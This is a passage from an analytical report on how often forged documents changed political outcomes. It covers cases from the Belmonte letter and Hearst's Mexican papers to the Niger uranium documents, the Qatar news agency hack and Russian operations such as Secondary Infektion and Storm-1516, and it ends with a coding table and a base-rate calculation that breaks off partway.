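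The government of President Enrique Peñaranda declared a state of siege and expelled Wendler within days. *El Diario*, a La Paz newspaper, printed the letter on 24 July, after Wendler had left, so the public had no chance to hear a rebuttal before the government acted. According to *Prompt Reprisals*, a press report sent from La Paz on 21 July, police made arrests and the authorities suspended four newspapers. The state of siege also automatically dissolved the Nationalist Revolutionary Movement (MNR), an opposition party that attacked the profits of the big mining companies.

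Several people doubted the letter straight away. Berlin called it a forgery. The Auckland Star's *United States and Bolivia* (1941) reported that Germany had given Bolivia's chargé d'affaires three days to leave, although the two countries did not break off relations. Víctor Paz Estenssoro, the leader of the MNR, told Congress that the letter was an obvious fabrication. The plotters supposedly planned to cross La Paz quietly at night on bicycles, and Paz pointed out that the city's streets are far too steep for that. He demanded an investigation, but nobody in the government took up the demand.

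Some American officials also had suspicions. In September Adolf Berle, an assistant secretary of state, warned colleagues that British intelligence was making South America look more dangerous than it was. In a radio address on 11 September, President Franklin Roosevelt nonetheless listed the attempt to subvert Bolivia among Nazi plots.

Peñaranda's foreign policy was already firmly pro-American, according to *1941 Bolivia* (2013), and in May the government had taken over a German-run airline. Lupton and colleagues found that American officials acted on the false intelligence, for instance by agreeing to military cooperation with Bolivia. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States* records agreements with Bolivia on a military aviation mission, signed on 4 September 1941, and on lend-lease, signed on 6 December. But Washington would probably have made similar agreements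 without the letter, because it was seeking closer ties across South America. The same volume covers lend-lease negotiations with Argentina, Brazil and Chile, and American efforts to push Axis companies out of the airlines of all three.

The letter is coded as decisive for Wendler's expulsion because governments rarely expel the head of a legation without a specific accusation, and nothing suggests that Peñaranda was about to do so before the letter arrived. But the forgery removed Wendler only about six months early, since Bolivia broke off relations with Germany in January 1942, as most of the American republics did after Pearl Harbor. The letter was more of a pretext for the crackdown on the MNR, a party Peñaranda had good reason to want out of the way.

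The forgery was exposed too late to help its victims. A British newspaper reported in 1979 that British agents had forged the letter, and H. Montgomery Hyde, who had worked for British Security Coordination, described the operation in a 1982 book. Until then the victims had to live with the accusation. After the MNR helped overthrow Peñaranda in December 1943, the State Department's *Circular telegram* cited Paz's supposed part in Belmonte's "subversive activities" of 1941 as one reason not to recognise the new government. The United States withheld recognition until June 1944. Fenthol, whom later writers took for a British invention, was a real person who spent three years in a Brazilian internment camp.

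### The map of South America, 1941

British Security Coordination also supplied the "secret map made in Germany" that Roosevelt described in a speech on 27 October 1941. The map showed South America divided into a few large states under German control. In Mental Floss' *The Astounding Counterfeit Nazi Invasion Map You've Never Heard Of*, the historian Nicholas Cull explains that the forgers worked from real Nazi-made maps and moved the borders to upset as many people as possible. Big Think's *A Map of Nazi South America (Forged by the British)* notes that it was labelled as a map of air routes, which made it look like a working document rather than propaganda.

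Roosevelt may have had doubts. A draft of his speech described the map as "of undoubted authenticity", but he crossed the phrase out, according to Commonplace Facts' *How a Forged Nazi Map Fooled Roosevelt* (2025). Cull thinks Roosevelt may have known the map was forged. Germany immediately denied everything, and its propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, called the map a "grand swindle", according to The National Interest's *The History of Fake News*. But Roosevelt refused to publish the map, supposedly to protect the source, so nobody outside the government could test it.

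Roosevelt's policy predated the map. He had announced on 11 September that American ships would shoot on sight at German vessels in a wide zone of the Atlantic, as American Heritage's *Big Leak* describes. His speech about the map was partly meant to help loosen the Neutrality Act, which kept American merchant ships unarmed and out of war zones. The House had already voted 259 to 138 on 17 October to let them carry guns. On 13 November it approved a broader bill by only 212 to 194. The broader bill was harder to support, so the smaller majority doesn't show that the map failed, but the votes give no sign of a surge in support either. A German submarine had also sunk an American destroyer, the *Reuben James*, on 31 October, killing about 100 sailors. The United States entered the war because Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and Germany then declared war. The map is coded "no visible effect".

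### Hearst's Mexican documents, 1927

In November 1927 William Randolph Hearst's newspapers, the largest chain in the United States, began printing what looked like secret Mexican government files. The files appeared to show that President Plutarco Elías Calles was running a Bolshevik campaign against the United States. On 9 December the newspapers also alleged that Calles had provided $1.2 million for three American senators and that a fourth had received $15,000 "for services rendered to the proletariat of the world", according to Hawke's Bay Tribune's *Hearst Papers' Charges* (1927).

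Hearst had a motive to believe the documents, because his family owned a huge ranch in northern Mexico and the Mexican government was redistributing land. Miguel Avila had supplied the papers, and Hearst testified that he paid "$15,000 or $16,000" for them, Time reported. Hearst admitted to the senators that there was no evidence that any of them had received money.

The Senate acted faster than anyone had in Bolivia, ordering an investigation the day the bribery story appeared. Hearst gave the committee the names the newspapers had left out: William Borah of Idaho, George Norris of Nebraska, Thomas Heflin of Alabama and Robert La Follette of Wisconsin. Borah, Heflin and La Follette immediately appeared before the committee to deny the charge, according to *The Mexican Incident*. On 19 December the Democratic leader, Joseph Robinson, told the Senate that the evidence conclusively cleared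 all four, as *Charges of Bribery* reported.

The hearings, which the Senate (1927) published in three parts, ran from 15 December to 7 January. The best evidence came from genuine state papers that Calles had written and signed, which investigators could compare with Hearst's documents. *Spurious Documents*, a press report of 8 January 1928, says that the committee exonerated everyone named in Hearst's documents and that Avila was accused of forging them. A year later the committee unanimously declared them forgeries. According to *Graft Charges*, it also rejected a separate set, in which Borah and Norris appeared to have taken $100,000 each from the Soviet ambassador in Paris, and described an elaborate system for distributing such forgeries.

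The 1928 press report also says that Hearst's story brought the two countries "unpleasantly near to war" within days, but the two governments' behaviour doesn't support that. Relations had been at their worst early in 1927, when Secretary of State Frank Kellogg accused Mexico of spreading Bolshevism and Americans worried about a war over Mexican oil and land laws. President Calvin Coolidge then chose conciliation and sent a new ambassador, Dwight Morrow, who arrived in October and was soon having breakfast with Calles. In November, after Hearst's papers had begun to print the forgeries, the Mexican Supreme Court ruled in favour of an American oil company, and within weeks Mexico's Congress amended the oil law. In December the aviator Charles Lindbergh flew to Mexico City on a goodwill visit at Morrow's invitation.

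This case is coded "no visible effect" rather than "backfired" because Hearst looked foolish but suffered no measured loss. The forgery reached millions of readers through a major newspaper chain, but it failed because the people who decided policy towards Mexico had no use for it. If Hearst had published the documents in January 1927, when Kellogg was looking for evidence of Bolshevism in Mexico, the State Department might have received them more favorably.

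### The Niger uranium documents, 2002 to 2003

In late 2001 and early 2002, Italy's military intelligence service sent the CIA three reports that Iraq had arranged to buy uranium from Niger. The claim was alarming because uranium can be enriched to make a nuclear bomb. The reports drew on forged documents that the Americans had not yet seen. On 12 February 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, concluded that Iraq was probably looking for uranium abroad. Vice-President Dick Cheney read its analysis that day and asked what the CIA thought, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Yellowcake to 'Plamegate'*.

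The CIA sent a retired ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger. He reported that a uranium sale was very unlikely, but also that a former Nigerien official had described a 1999 meeting with Iraqis. Some analysts took that meeting as a sign that Iraq was interested, and the trip changed few minds. According to the official account reprinted in *Niger Uranium, Some Background II* (2005), the American intelligence agencies repeated the Niger claim in their October 2002 joint assessment of Iraq's weapons.

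The papers reached American officials only that month. Rocco Martino, an Italian who sold information, had offered them to the journalist Elisabetta Burba, who gave copies to the US embassy in Rome on 9 October. State Department analysts suspected almost at once that they were fakes. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that a Senate committee faulted the CIA for obtaining and examining them only well after they became available. The CIA received the papers in translation in February 2003, and the translators had smoothed out the errors of grammar and format that would have revealed the forgery.

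The forged Niger documents contained obvious mistakes. According to Leading to War, one letter dated October 2000 bore the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. The signature of Niger's president on another document was a crude imitation. A phone call to Niger's embassy could have exposed the error about the foreign minister.

On 28 January 2003 President George W. Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa. In February American officials gave the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, documents purporting to show a uranium deal. Its inspectors soon recognised them as forgeries, and its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council so on 7 March. The CIA agreed four days later, and the invasion of Iraq began on 20 March.

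The forgery was exposed 13 days before the war, when Bush could still have stopped it, but he did not delay. His going ahead is stronger evidence of a pretext than a government's refusal to withdraw once troops are fighting.

The earlier record supports the same conclusion. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*, Secretary of State Colin Powell was still calling the containment of Iraq a successful policy in February 2001. The attacks of 11 September changed the administration's attitude, and the first report about Niger came five weeks later. Bush asked for a war plan in November 2001. By July 2002 the head of MI6 had returned from Washington and told the British prime minister, Tony Blair, that officials there saw military action as inevitable. Congress authorised force on 10 and 11 October, by 296 votes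 to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate, before anyone in Washington had properly examined the documents.

Analysts who thought that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme relied mainly on its purchases of aluminium tubes, not on uranium from Niger. In early October the CIA had persuaded the White House to remove a uranium claim from another of Bush's speeches.

The forgery may deserve more weight, because a nuclear threat frightened the public more than a chemical one and members of Congress voted after intelligence agencies had repeated the claim. But about 80 representatives would have had to change sides to defeat the resolution, and they had heard many other accusations against Iraq. The British also said their claim had never depended on the forged papers. Lord Butler's official review accepted this in 2004 and called the claim "well-founded", although critics still dispute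 the quality of the other evidence.

This report codes the forged Niger uranium documents as "contributory". In July 2003 the White House conceded that the uranium sentence should not have been in the speech. Nobody has established beyond dispute who made the documents or why, and the motive may simply have been Martino's wish to sell them.

### The false statements on Qatar's news agency, 2017

Soon after midnight on 24 May 2017, Qatar's state news agency published remarks that the emir, Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, had supposedly made at a military graduation ceremony. In them, he appeared to call Iran an Islamic power that it would be unwise to confront, describe Hamas as the legitimate representative of the Palestinians, and doubt that President Donald Trump would last long in office. The emir had attended the ceremony but had not given a speech. Hackers had broken into the agency's website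 and social media accounts.

The forgery was only text, but it served much the same purpose as the 2022 deepfake in which President Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainians to surrender, since both attributed false statements to a head of state. The hackers also had an advantage over most forgers because they published the fake through a gatekeeper and so didn't need to persuade one to accept it.

Qatar announced the hack that night. Broadcasters in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates kept reporting the remarks as genuine for hours, and both countries blocked Al Jazeera, the Qatari television network, and other Qatari news sites. Qatar had 12 days to rebut the remarks before Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut off diplomatic relations on 5 June. Qatar's neighbours closed their airspace and ports to it, and Saudi Arabia shut its only land border.

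The FBI and Britain's National Crime Agency helped Qatar investigate, and Qatari officials concluded that the hackers had been inside the news agency's systems since April. Who sent them remains disputed. In July *The Washington Post* reported that, according to American intelligence officials, senior Emirati officials had discussed the plan on 23 May, the day before the hack. The American officials were unsure whether the Emirates had carried out the hack or paid somebody else to do it. The Emirates denied involvement, and earlier reports had pointed to Russian hackers.

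If the American account is right, at least one of the four governments knew the remarks were false when it punished Qatar for its policies. Even if that account is wrong, all four had heard Qatar's denial well before they acted. They also had an old quarrel with Qatar over its support for the Muslim Brotherhood, its friendlier relations with Iran and Al Jazeera's coverage. Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Bahrain had withdrawn their ambassadors for eight months in 2014 over similar complaints. Days before the hack, Trump had visited Riyadh and called for the isolation of Iran, which may have persuaded them that Washington would not object.

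In late June the four governments gave Qatar 13 demands, including that it close Al Jazeera and a Turkish military base. None concerned the emir's supposed remarks. If the remarks had been the real grievance, an apology or a retraction would have been an obvious demand.

The forgery is coded as contributory and is the clearest pretext among the modern cases. It may have affected the timing of the blockade, because it gave broadcasters friendly to the blockading states two weeks of material against Qatar. The investigators' findings had no effect on the blockade, which lasted until January 2021. By then Qatar had met almost none of the demands.

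### Three shorter cases

**The Friedjung trial, 1909.** Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia in 1908 and came close to war with Serbia the following spring. On 25 March 1909 the historian Heinrich Friedjung published an article accusing Croatian and Serbian politicians within the empire of taking money from Serbia. His evidence came from the Austrian foreign ministry, through its legation in Belgrade. The article could have helped to justify a war, but Serbia backed down within a week, so the ministry no longer needed it. The politicians sued for libel. In court that December, evidence showed that a Belgrade professor who had supposedly chaired a conspirators' meeting was in Berlin at the time, and Friedjung had to concede that documents were false. The embarrassment also helped to undo a mass treason trial in Zagreb, where a court had convicted 31 Serbs on other fabricated evidence. The authorities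 released them in 1910. János Forgách, the minister in Belgrade, lost that post and went to a much less important one in Dresden. The forgery is coded as backfired, although Forgách returned to Vienna in 1913 and was an influential advocate of war with Serbia in July 1914.

**The Sisson documents, 1918.** Edgar Sisson, who represented the American government's wartime propaganda committee in Petrograd, obtained 68 documents that appeared to prove that Lenin and other Bolshevik leaders were paid German agents. The committee released them to newspapers in September 1918. British officials doubted that the most damaging papers were authentic, but two American scholars, J. Franklin Jameson and Samuel Harper, vouched for most of the collection after a hurried examination. In 1956 the diplomat and historian George Kennan showed that papers from supposedly unconnected offices had been typed on the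 same machines. President Woodrow Wilson had seen the documents by the summer of 1918, so they could have influenced his decision in July to send troops to Russia. But his instructions dealt with a stranded Czech army and military stores, and American soldiers had landed before the public saw the documents. The United States refused to recognise the Soviet government until 1933, but it had many other reasons, including unpaid debts and revolutionary propaganda. The case is therefore coded as "no visible effect".

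**The Tanaka Memorial.** In December 1929 a Chinese magazine published a plan for conquering Manchuria, China and eventually the world, which the Japanese prime minister Tanaka Giichi had supposedly submitted to the emperor in 1927. Nobody has found a Japanese original, and the text contains mistakes that a prime minister's staff were unlikely to make, such as placing the elder statesman Yamagata Aritomo at a discussion that would have taken place after his death. Historians have suspected Chinese authors, and Soviet intelligence may have helped to spread the text. Japanese diplomats repeatedly denounced it, and at the League of Nations in 1932 Japan's delegate, Matsuoka Yōsuke, challenged the Chinese delegate, Wellington Koo, to prove that it was genuine. Koo replied that Japan's conduct in Manchuria was the best proof. Japan had invaded the region the year before, and the League condemned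 the invasion in 1933 after sending its own commission to investigate. The forgery convinced many people because Japan seemed to be following it, but governments could already see what Japan was doing without it. It is coded "no visible effect", although American wartime propaganda films went on quoting it as genuine.

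## Soviet and Russian forgery campaigns as a record of attempts

Historians are more likely to write about famous forgeries than forgotten ones, so a success rate based only on cases like the Zinoviev letter would probably be too high. State forgery programmes provide the nearest thing to a full list of attempts, because their targets tried to record every fake they could find, including those that failed.

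The Soviet programme is the best documented. Soviet officials used the term "active measures" for covert or deceptive operations that supported their foreign policy, such as running front organisations and planting forged documents.

### What the American government counted

In 1961 American officials told the Senate Judiciary Committee about 31 documents they had identified as communist forgeries, according to the US State Department's *Soviet Active Measures* (1983). *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982), a folder of White House papers at the Reagan Library, includes an estimate by the International Communication Agency, as the US Information Agency was then called. The agency reported that three or four forgeries of American documents had come to light each year from 1945 to 1975, and that the number had doubled since 1976.

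If the agency meant that the annual rate had doubled, its figures imply between 130 and 170 forgeries by the end of 1981. They also imply about 50 or 60 by 1961, so the Senate list was probably incomplete.

In February 1980 the House Intelligence Committee published a 105-page CIA study of Soviet forgery and propaganda. According to U.S. News & World Report's *Department of Dirty Tricks, Soviet Style* (1980), the CIA believed that as many as 50 technicians from the KGB, the Soviet security service, worked on forgeries. It thought that the Soviets had stopped producing forgeries for four years in the mid-1970s, for reasons it could not explain, and had then reached a new peak in 1978 and 1979. The International Communication Agency's explanation was that forgeries were rare when relations between the superpowers were good and increased when relations worsened.

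All these figures come from the government the forgeries targeted. Congress received the CIA study while it was debating whether to give the agency more freedom to run covert operations, so the CIA had a reason to make the KGB look dangerous. Officials could also have dismissed embarrassing genuine documents as forgeries.

US officials often inferred who had made a fake from who benefited from it. The State Department conceded in *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987) that nobody could establish the source of most forgeries with certainty. Its best general evidence came from defectors. The count of Soviet forgeries may therefore include some made by private individuals or other governments, and it omits any that nobody detected.

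The evidence was much stronger in one case. In August 1986 a letter surfaced in Washington in which an official of the US Information Agency appeared to describe a plan to exaggerate the death toll from the Chernobyl accident. The Americans had earlier given a Czechoslovak diplomat a uniquely marked copy of a genuine letter by the same official on another subject. The forgery carried the same mark, and the diplomat later admitted sending his copy to Prague.

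### Making and planting a forgery

The State Department explained in 1983 that the idea for a forgery could come from KGB headquarters or from KGB officers in the target country. The KGB's leaders or senior Communist Party officials had to approve the idea, depending on how sensitive it was. KGB specialists then made the document, and the officers abroad arranged for it to appear. Most major forgeries took months, although the Soviets forged one State Department cable in two weeks.

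Forgers started from genuine material when they could. In 1982, for example, they took a circular letter that a New Orleans company had sent to pilots looking for work. They kept the letterhead and signature but replaced the text with a message about recruiting helicopter pilots for the South African air force. They distributed photocopies, which hid the joins and prevented anyone from examining the original.

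Copies of the forgeries usually arrived by post without a return address. A covering letter often claimed to be from an outraged insider who was too frightened to sign it. A "Top Secret" stamp made the document more interesting to newspapers, and the text tended to hint at American plots rather than make specific allegations that a journalist could check.

Some forgeries went privately to ministers or diplomats. The State Department considered these especially damaging, because the supposed author might never hear of the document and so could not deny it. An American count is also most likely to miss these forgeries.

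Experts found mistakes in most of the documents:

- A memo supposedly signed by the US commerce secretary misspelled the secretary's name.
- In a letter from General Alexander Haig, NATO's military commander, to Joseph Luns, its secretary general, the greeting was "Dear Joseph". Haig habitually wrote "Dear Joe".
- A US military memo used the British spelling "manoeuvre".
- A company letter referred to "competent bodies", a literal translation of a Russian euphemism for the security services.
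- The supposed author of a Zairian intelligence memo was working in Moscow when he was meant to have signed it.

Few newspaper readers would have noticed any of these, and poor quality did not always stop a forgery from spreading. In 1976 several European governments received a barely legible copy of a forged US State Department message about bribing foreign officials. American officials counted it as a success for the forgers, though by a low standard. The *Sunday Times* in London reported that the document was a forgery, and the Soviet news agency TASS then repeated the newspaper's account of the allegations without mentioning that the document was forged.

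### Ten forgeries and where they went

The State Department's 1983 paper describes ten forgeries in detail.

| Forgery | What it appeared to show | Where it went | What the press did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear target papers | American plans for nuclear strikes in Western Europe | Norwegian magazine, 1967, then many countries | Printed it as genuine |
| Field Manual 30-31B | US Army instructions for destabilising friendly countries | Turkey, 1975, then many countries | Printed it as genuine |
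| Letter to the US ambassador in Greece | A possible coup if the socialist Andreas Papandreou won the election | Athens newspapers, 1982 | Reported it as a probable fake |
| Haig's letter to Luns | A possible nuclear first strike, and pressure on reluctant Europeans | Belgian weekly, 1982 | Printed it as genuine |
| Commerce Department memo | An American plan to disrupt a Soviet gas pipeline to Europe | Journalists and European officials, 1982 | No recorded coverage |
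| Pilot recruitment letter | American help for South Africa and for a failed coup in Seychelles | African newspapers, 1982 | Printed it as genuine |
| Defense Department press release | Insults to Argentina during the Falklands War | Latin American diplomats in Washington, 1982 | No recorded coverage |
| Memo on NATO exercises | NATO's responsibility for Italian air crashes | Italian news agencies, 1982 | Reported it as a fake |
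| Northrop sales letter | An offer of fighter aircraft to South Africa despite an arms embargo | Paris weekly, 1982; Zambian newspaper, 1983 | Printed it as genuine |
| Defense Department directive | American help in planning Israel's invasion of Lebanon | Arab countries and Arab communities in Europe, 1982 | No recorded coverage |

The press printed five of the ten forgeries as genuine and reported two as fakes. There is no record of coverage for the other three, and two of those were probably never meant for publication.

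The American reviews of 1982 and 1987 describe 14 other forgeries. Newspapers and magazines printed six of these without a warning and exposed three, while the other five received no recorded coverage. Across all three reviews, the press accepted 11 of 24 forgeries. The true acceptance rate was probably lower, because officials chose these examples to teach people about forgeries and had reason to pick memorable ones. The State Department wrote that many forgeries aimed at the media never got uncritical coverage, or got it only in openly pro-communist publications.

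Getting a forgery accepted by the press is also much easier than changing a decision. None of the 24 descriptions includes a government changing its policy, although the officials who wrote them wanted to show that forgeries were harmful. Some of the intended results didn't happen. In July 1978 journalists in Paris received a fake interview in which Vice-President Walter Mondale called the leaders of Israel and Egypt unsuitable peacemakers, but the two leaders signed the Camp David agreements that September. NATO began deploying its new missiles in Europe in 1983, despite the forged Haig letter and several similar fakes.

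In the pipeline case, the United States and its allies quarreled in the summer of 1982 because of President Ronald Reagan's real decision that June to extend sanctions to European companies supplying equipment for the pipeline. The code for all 24 is "no visible effect", though it is less certain for the forgeries sent privately to officials.

### Two forgeries that kept coming back

Field Manual 30-31B looked like a supplement to two genuine US Army manuals and carried a forged signature of General William Westmoreland, a former Army chief of staff. It described using extreme left-wing groups to protect American interests in friendly countries where communists seemed close to entering the government.

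The manual attracted little attention at first. A Turkish newspaper mentioned it in March 1975, and in September 1976 somebody left a photocopy on a bulletin board at the Philippine embassy in Bangkok. In the spring of 1978, the Red Brigades, an Italian left-wing terrorist group, kidnapped and murdered the former prime minister Aldo Moro. Two Spanish publications printed the manual that September. According to the report in the Reagan Library, a Spanish communist and a Cuban intelligence officer got it published. By 1982 the manual, or articles about it, had appeared in more than 20 countries.

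The manual spread in 1978 because Moro's murder had people asking who was behind the Red Brigades, and the manual seemed to offer an answer. It had no visible effect on Italian policy, and in 1979 the Italian government agreed to accept American cruise missiles.

The nuclear target papers circulated even longer. American officials denounced them as fakes when they first appeared in 1967, but they resurfaced more than 20 times. They reached London in June 1980, around the time the British government announced where it would base American cruise missiles. In September 1982 three Finnish doctors with no known communist connections treated them as authentic in a letter to Finland's largest newspaper, and that December city council members in Graz, Austria, asked questions based on them.

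The State Department concluded that a forgery's success often depended as much on what its recipients already believed as on the forger's skill, and it blamed prejudice when people kept accepting forgeries that had been exposed. This conclusion was convenient for a government that many Europeans distrusted for other reasons. The nuclear papers also support it only weakly, because they mixed genuine documents with altered and invented ones. Robert Lee Johnson, an American sergeant convicted of espionage in 1965, had given the Soviet Union at least some of the genuine ones. Readers who believed the papers were not entirely wrong, and the genuine material may help explain why the papers lasted so long.

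The places where the ten forgeries succeeded are better evidence for the State Department's conclusion. African newspapers printed the fakes about American support for South Africa, and a left-wing Belgian weekly printed the forged Haig letter. An Athens newspaper doubted the letter about a Greek coup, which surfaced after Papandreou had won the election and no coup had followed.

### Secondary Infektion, 2014 to 2020

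The internet allowed Russian forgers to publish without persuading an editor. Secondary Infektion, an operation run from Russia, did so for six years. Its name refers to a Soviet campaign of the 1980s that falsely blamed the United States for creating the AIDS virus. *Exposing Secondary Infektion* (Nimmo, Francois and colleagues, 2020), a study by the social media analysis company Graphika, found at least 2,500 posts in seven languages on more than 300 platforms. It identified more than 250 suspected forgeries, including letters attributed to American senators and a tweet attributed to Senator Marco Rubio that accused Britain of interfering in American elections.

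Almost none of the posts drew a measurable response. The operators typically created an account, posted one story and abandoned the account within an hour. This made the operation hard to trace, and researchers still do not know which Russian organisation ran it. But the accounts also had no followers, so hardly anybody saw the forgeries.

Poor quality was another weakness. One Swedish article misspelled the first name of Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister, in its headline, and readers on several forums mocked posts as the work of Russian trolls. The researchers suggested that the operators might have been working to meet quotas, whether or not anyone believed what they produced.

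The operation's one success involved no known forgery. In October 2019 it posted what appeared to be genuine documents from trade talks between Britain and the United States. They attracted little attention until somebody emailed them to British activists and the Labour Party. Labour's leader, Jeremy Corbyn, presented them to the press during the general election campaign, which Labour lost. Like the emails stolen from the Democratic National Committee in 2016, these documents were a leak, so they are not in the counts.

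This report codes the forgeries Graphika examined as "no visible effect". Platforms had probably deleted some of the posts before Graphika looked, and its searches would not have found a private email to an official. But a company that investigates influence operations has little reason to understate their impact, so its finding that the forgeries failed is more credible.

### The Greenland letter, 2019

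In November 2019 a letter appeared online that seemed to be from Greenland's foreign minister, Ane Lone Bagger, to the American senator Tom Cotton. High North News reported that it carried the Greenland government's letterhead and a case number. In it, Bagger appeared to discuss secret American support for a referendum on independence from Denmark and to ask for a 30% increase in American funding.

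*Secondary Infektion redux*, by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, found that the spread of the 2019 Greenland letter closely resembled Secondary Infektion, but found no clear evidence of a link. In January 2022, Denmark's security and intelligence service judged it highly likely that Russian agents had made the letter to create conflict between Denmark, Greenland and the United States, according to United24 Media's *Russia Forged Letter in 2019 Claiming US Wanted to Buy Greenland*. Russia denied involvement.

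The letter's reputation grew after Donald Trump renewed his demand for Greenland in December 2024. Euromaidan Press' *Danish Intelligence* reported that the forgery might have triggered Trump's interest in buying the island, but he had already proposed the purchase in August 2019, three months before the letter surfaced. The theory would require an earlier private copy, and none has come to light. The letter had no lasting political impact, according to the Belfer Center's *Arctic Governance, Geopolitics, and Security*, and its code is "no visible effect".

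### Storm-1516, since 2023

Storm-1516, a more recent Russian operation named by Microsoft, has reached far more people. It has been active since at least August 2023. In May 2025 the SGDSN, France's secretariat for defence and national security, published an analysis by its agency VIGINUM of 77 Storm-1516 operations up to early March 2025. Of these, 35 attacked Ukraine and its leaders, and at least 20 targeted elections in Europe and the United States.

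More than half of the operations used cheapfake videos in which amateur actors played roles such as whistle-blowers. The operators also forged documents, such as an invoice for a €4.5 million Bugatti that Ukraine's first lady had supposedly bought. From February 2024 they used AI to generate voices and faces. In October 2024 they published a probable deepfake in which a real former student appeared to accuse Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, of sexual assault.

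The operators pay to get their fakes in front of people. An anonymous account or a paid influencer usually posted the video first. In at least half of the operations, a news website, most often in Africa or the Middle East, then ran an article about the video that pro-Russian accounts could cite as an independent source. The news site *The South African* admitted receiving about €620 to publish a false story that Germany would take in 1.9 million Kenyan workers. The owner of an American X account admitted receiving $100 to post a fake video of Haitians voting illegally.

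Soviet forgers also hoped that newspapers in one country would quote those in another. Storm-1516 can buy the first article and then repeat the story on a network of at least 293 websites, many of which use AI to rewrite real news.

The resulting stories have often received millions of views on X, and sometimes tens of millions. The Walz video had more than five million in under 24 hours. Another story accused President Zelensky of having an Egyptian journalist murdered, and researchers at Clemson University found that it appeared in 35% of X posts containing "Zelensky" in the 48 hours after its release. The videos vary in quality, as Secondary Infektion's forgeries did, so paid distribution probably explains more of the difference in reach than better fakes do.

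View counts are weak evidence of belief because they can include automated accounts, repeat viewings and people who already disliked the target. A few politicians repeated the stories, which is closer to evidence of influence. While Congress was arguing over aid to Ukraine, some members spread a false claim that Zelensky had bought two yachts for $75 million. But opposition to the aid was already strong, and Congress approved about $61 billion in April 2024. Nobody has shown that any of the 77 operations changed an election result or a government's decision, so the group is coded "no visible effect".

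The French government, like the American government in the 1980s, was both a target of such campaigns and an accuser. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) singled out the 2024 French parliamentary election as an example of interference by Storm-1516. VIGINUM described only one operation against that election, a fake campaign website that offered voters €100 for supporting President Emmanuel Macron's coalition.

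The network's output has since grown. Microsoft counted more than 1,000 AI-generated videos made for it in the first three months of 2026, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks* (2026). This figure can't be compared directly with the French count, because one operation may use many videos. Any success rate also depends on which unit is counted. If one operation in 100 succeeded and each used ten videos, the success rate per video would be one in 1,000.

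## How often a forgery changed the outcome, and under what conditions

Of the 19 individual forgeries coded so far, only one was probably decisive, in the expulsion of a German diplomat from Bolivia. The table lists all 19 with the six conditions. The first ten were attempts to influence elections or domestic power, and the last nine concerned diplomacy or war. A dash means the condition doesn't apply. For example, voters don't need a pretext to choose a candidate.

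| Case | Code | Accepted by a gatekeeper | Rebuttal window | Fitted existing beliefs | Margin or deciders | Response | Pretext wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roorback hoax, US, 1844 | No visible effect | Yes | Over 2 months | Partly | 1.4 points | Disproved within weeks | – |
| Morey letter, US, 1880 | No visible effect (decisive in California) | Yes | 11–13 days | Yes | 2 points in New York | Slow, but disproved before the vote | – |
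| Zinoviev letter, UK, 1924 | Contributory | Yes | 4 days | Yes | 13.5 points | Denials failed | – |
| Cohen Plan, Brazil, 1937 | Contributory | Yes | About a day | Yes | Few deciders | None in time | Yes |
| Tydings photograph, Maryland, 1950 | Contributory | Partly | 5 days or less | Yes | 7.0 points | Too late | – |
| Brandi letter, Brazil, 1955 | No visible effect | Yes | 16 days | Yes | 2–3 points | Disproved after the vote | – |
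| "Canuck" letter, New Hampshire, 1972 | Contributory | Yes | 12 days | Partly | 9 points | Emotional outburst | – |
| St Kitts documents, India, 1989 | No visible effect | Yes | 3 months | No | Hung parliament | Denied | – |
| Killian documents, US, 2004 | No visible effect | Yes | 8 weeks | Partly | 2.4 points | Discredited within 2 weeks | – |
| Trias account, Barcelona, 2014 | No visible effect | Yes | 7 months | Yes | 2.5 points | Bank denied it within days | – |
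| Friedjung papers, Austria-Hungary, 1909 | Backfired | Yes | Under a week | Yes | Few deciders | Disproved in court | At first |
| Sisson documents, US, 1918 | No visible effect | Yes | Published after the decision | Yes | Few deciders | Disproved in 1956 | Partly |
| Hearst documents, US and Mexico, 1927 | No visible effect | Yes | No fixed date | Partly | Few deciders | Disproved within weeks | No |
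| Tanaka Memorial, China and Japan, 1929 | No visible effect | Yes | About 3 years | Yes | Few deciders | Repeated denials | No |
| Belmonte letter, Bolivia, 1941 | Decisive | Yes | Days | Yes | Few deciders | Denied at once, ignored | Partly |
| Map of South America, US, 1941 | No visible effect | Yes | 17 days | Yes | Few deciders | Denied at once, ignored | Yes |
| Niger documents, US, 2002–03 | Contributory | Yes | Over a year | Yes | Few deciders | Disproved 13 days before the war | Yes |
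| Qatar news agency, 2017 | Contributory | Yes | 12 days | Yes | Few deciders | Denied the same night | Yes |
| Greenland letter, 2019 | No visible effect | No | No fixed date | Partly | Few deciders | Exposed | No |

The table omits three groups of Soviet and Russian fakes because too little is known about most of their individual items. The groups are the 24 forgeries that American officials described in the 1980s, the 250 or more from Secondary Infektion, and Storm-1516's 77 operations. They appear below as evidence of how often forgers fail.

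### The base rate and its range

None of the ten election forgeries decided who won the office at stake. Four contributed to the outcome and six had no visible effect. Of the nine forgeries in diplomacy and war, one decided the outcome, two contributed to it, five had no visible effect and one backfired.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the chance of a forgery deciding an election is zero. If the true rate were 10%, a run of ten cases without a success would still happen about 35% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). A better method gives both an estimate and a range:

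1. Count the cases, *n*, and the decisive ones, *k*. For elections, *n* = 10 and *k* = 0.
2. Add 0.5 to the decisive cases and 0.5 to the others. This gives a Beta(*k* + 0.5, *n* − *k* + 0.5) distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible share between 0% and 100% is. For elections it is Beta(0.5, 10.5).
3. Divide the first number by the sum of both to get the average of the curve, which serves as the estimate. Here it is 0.5 / 11, or about 5%.
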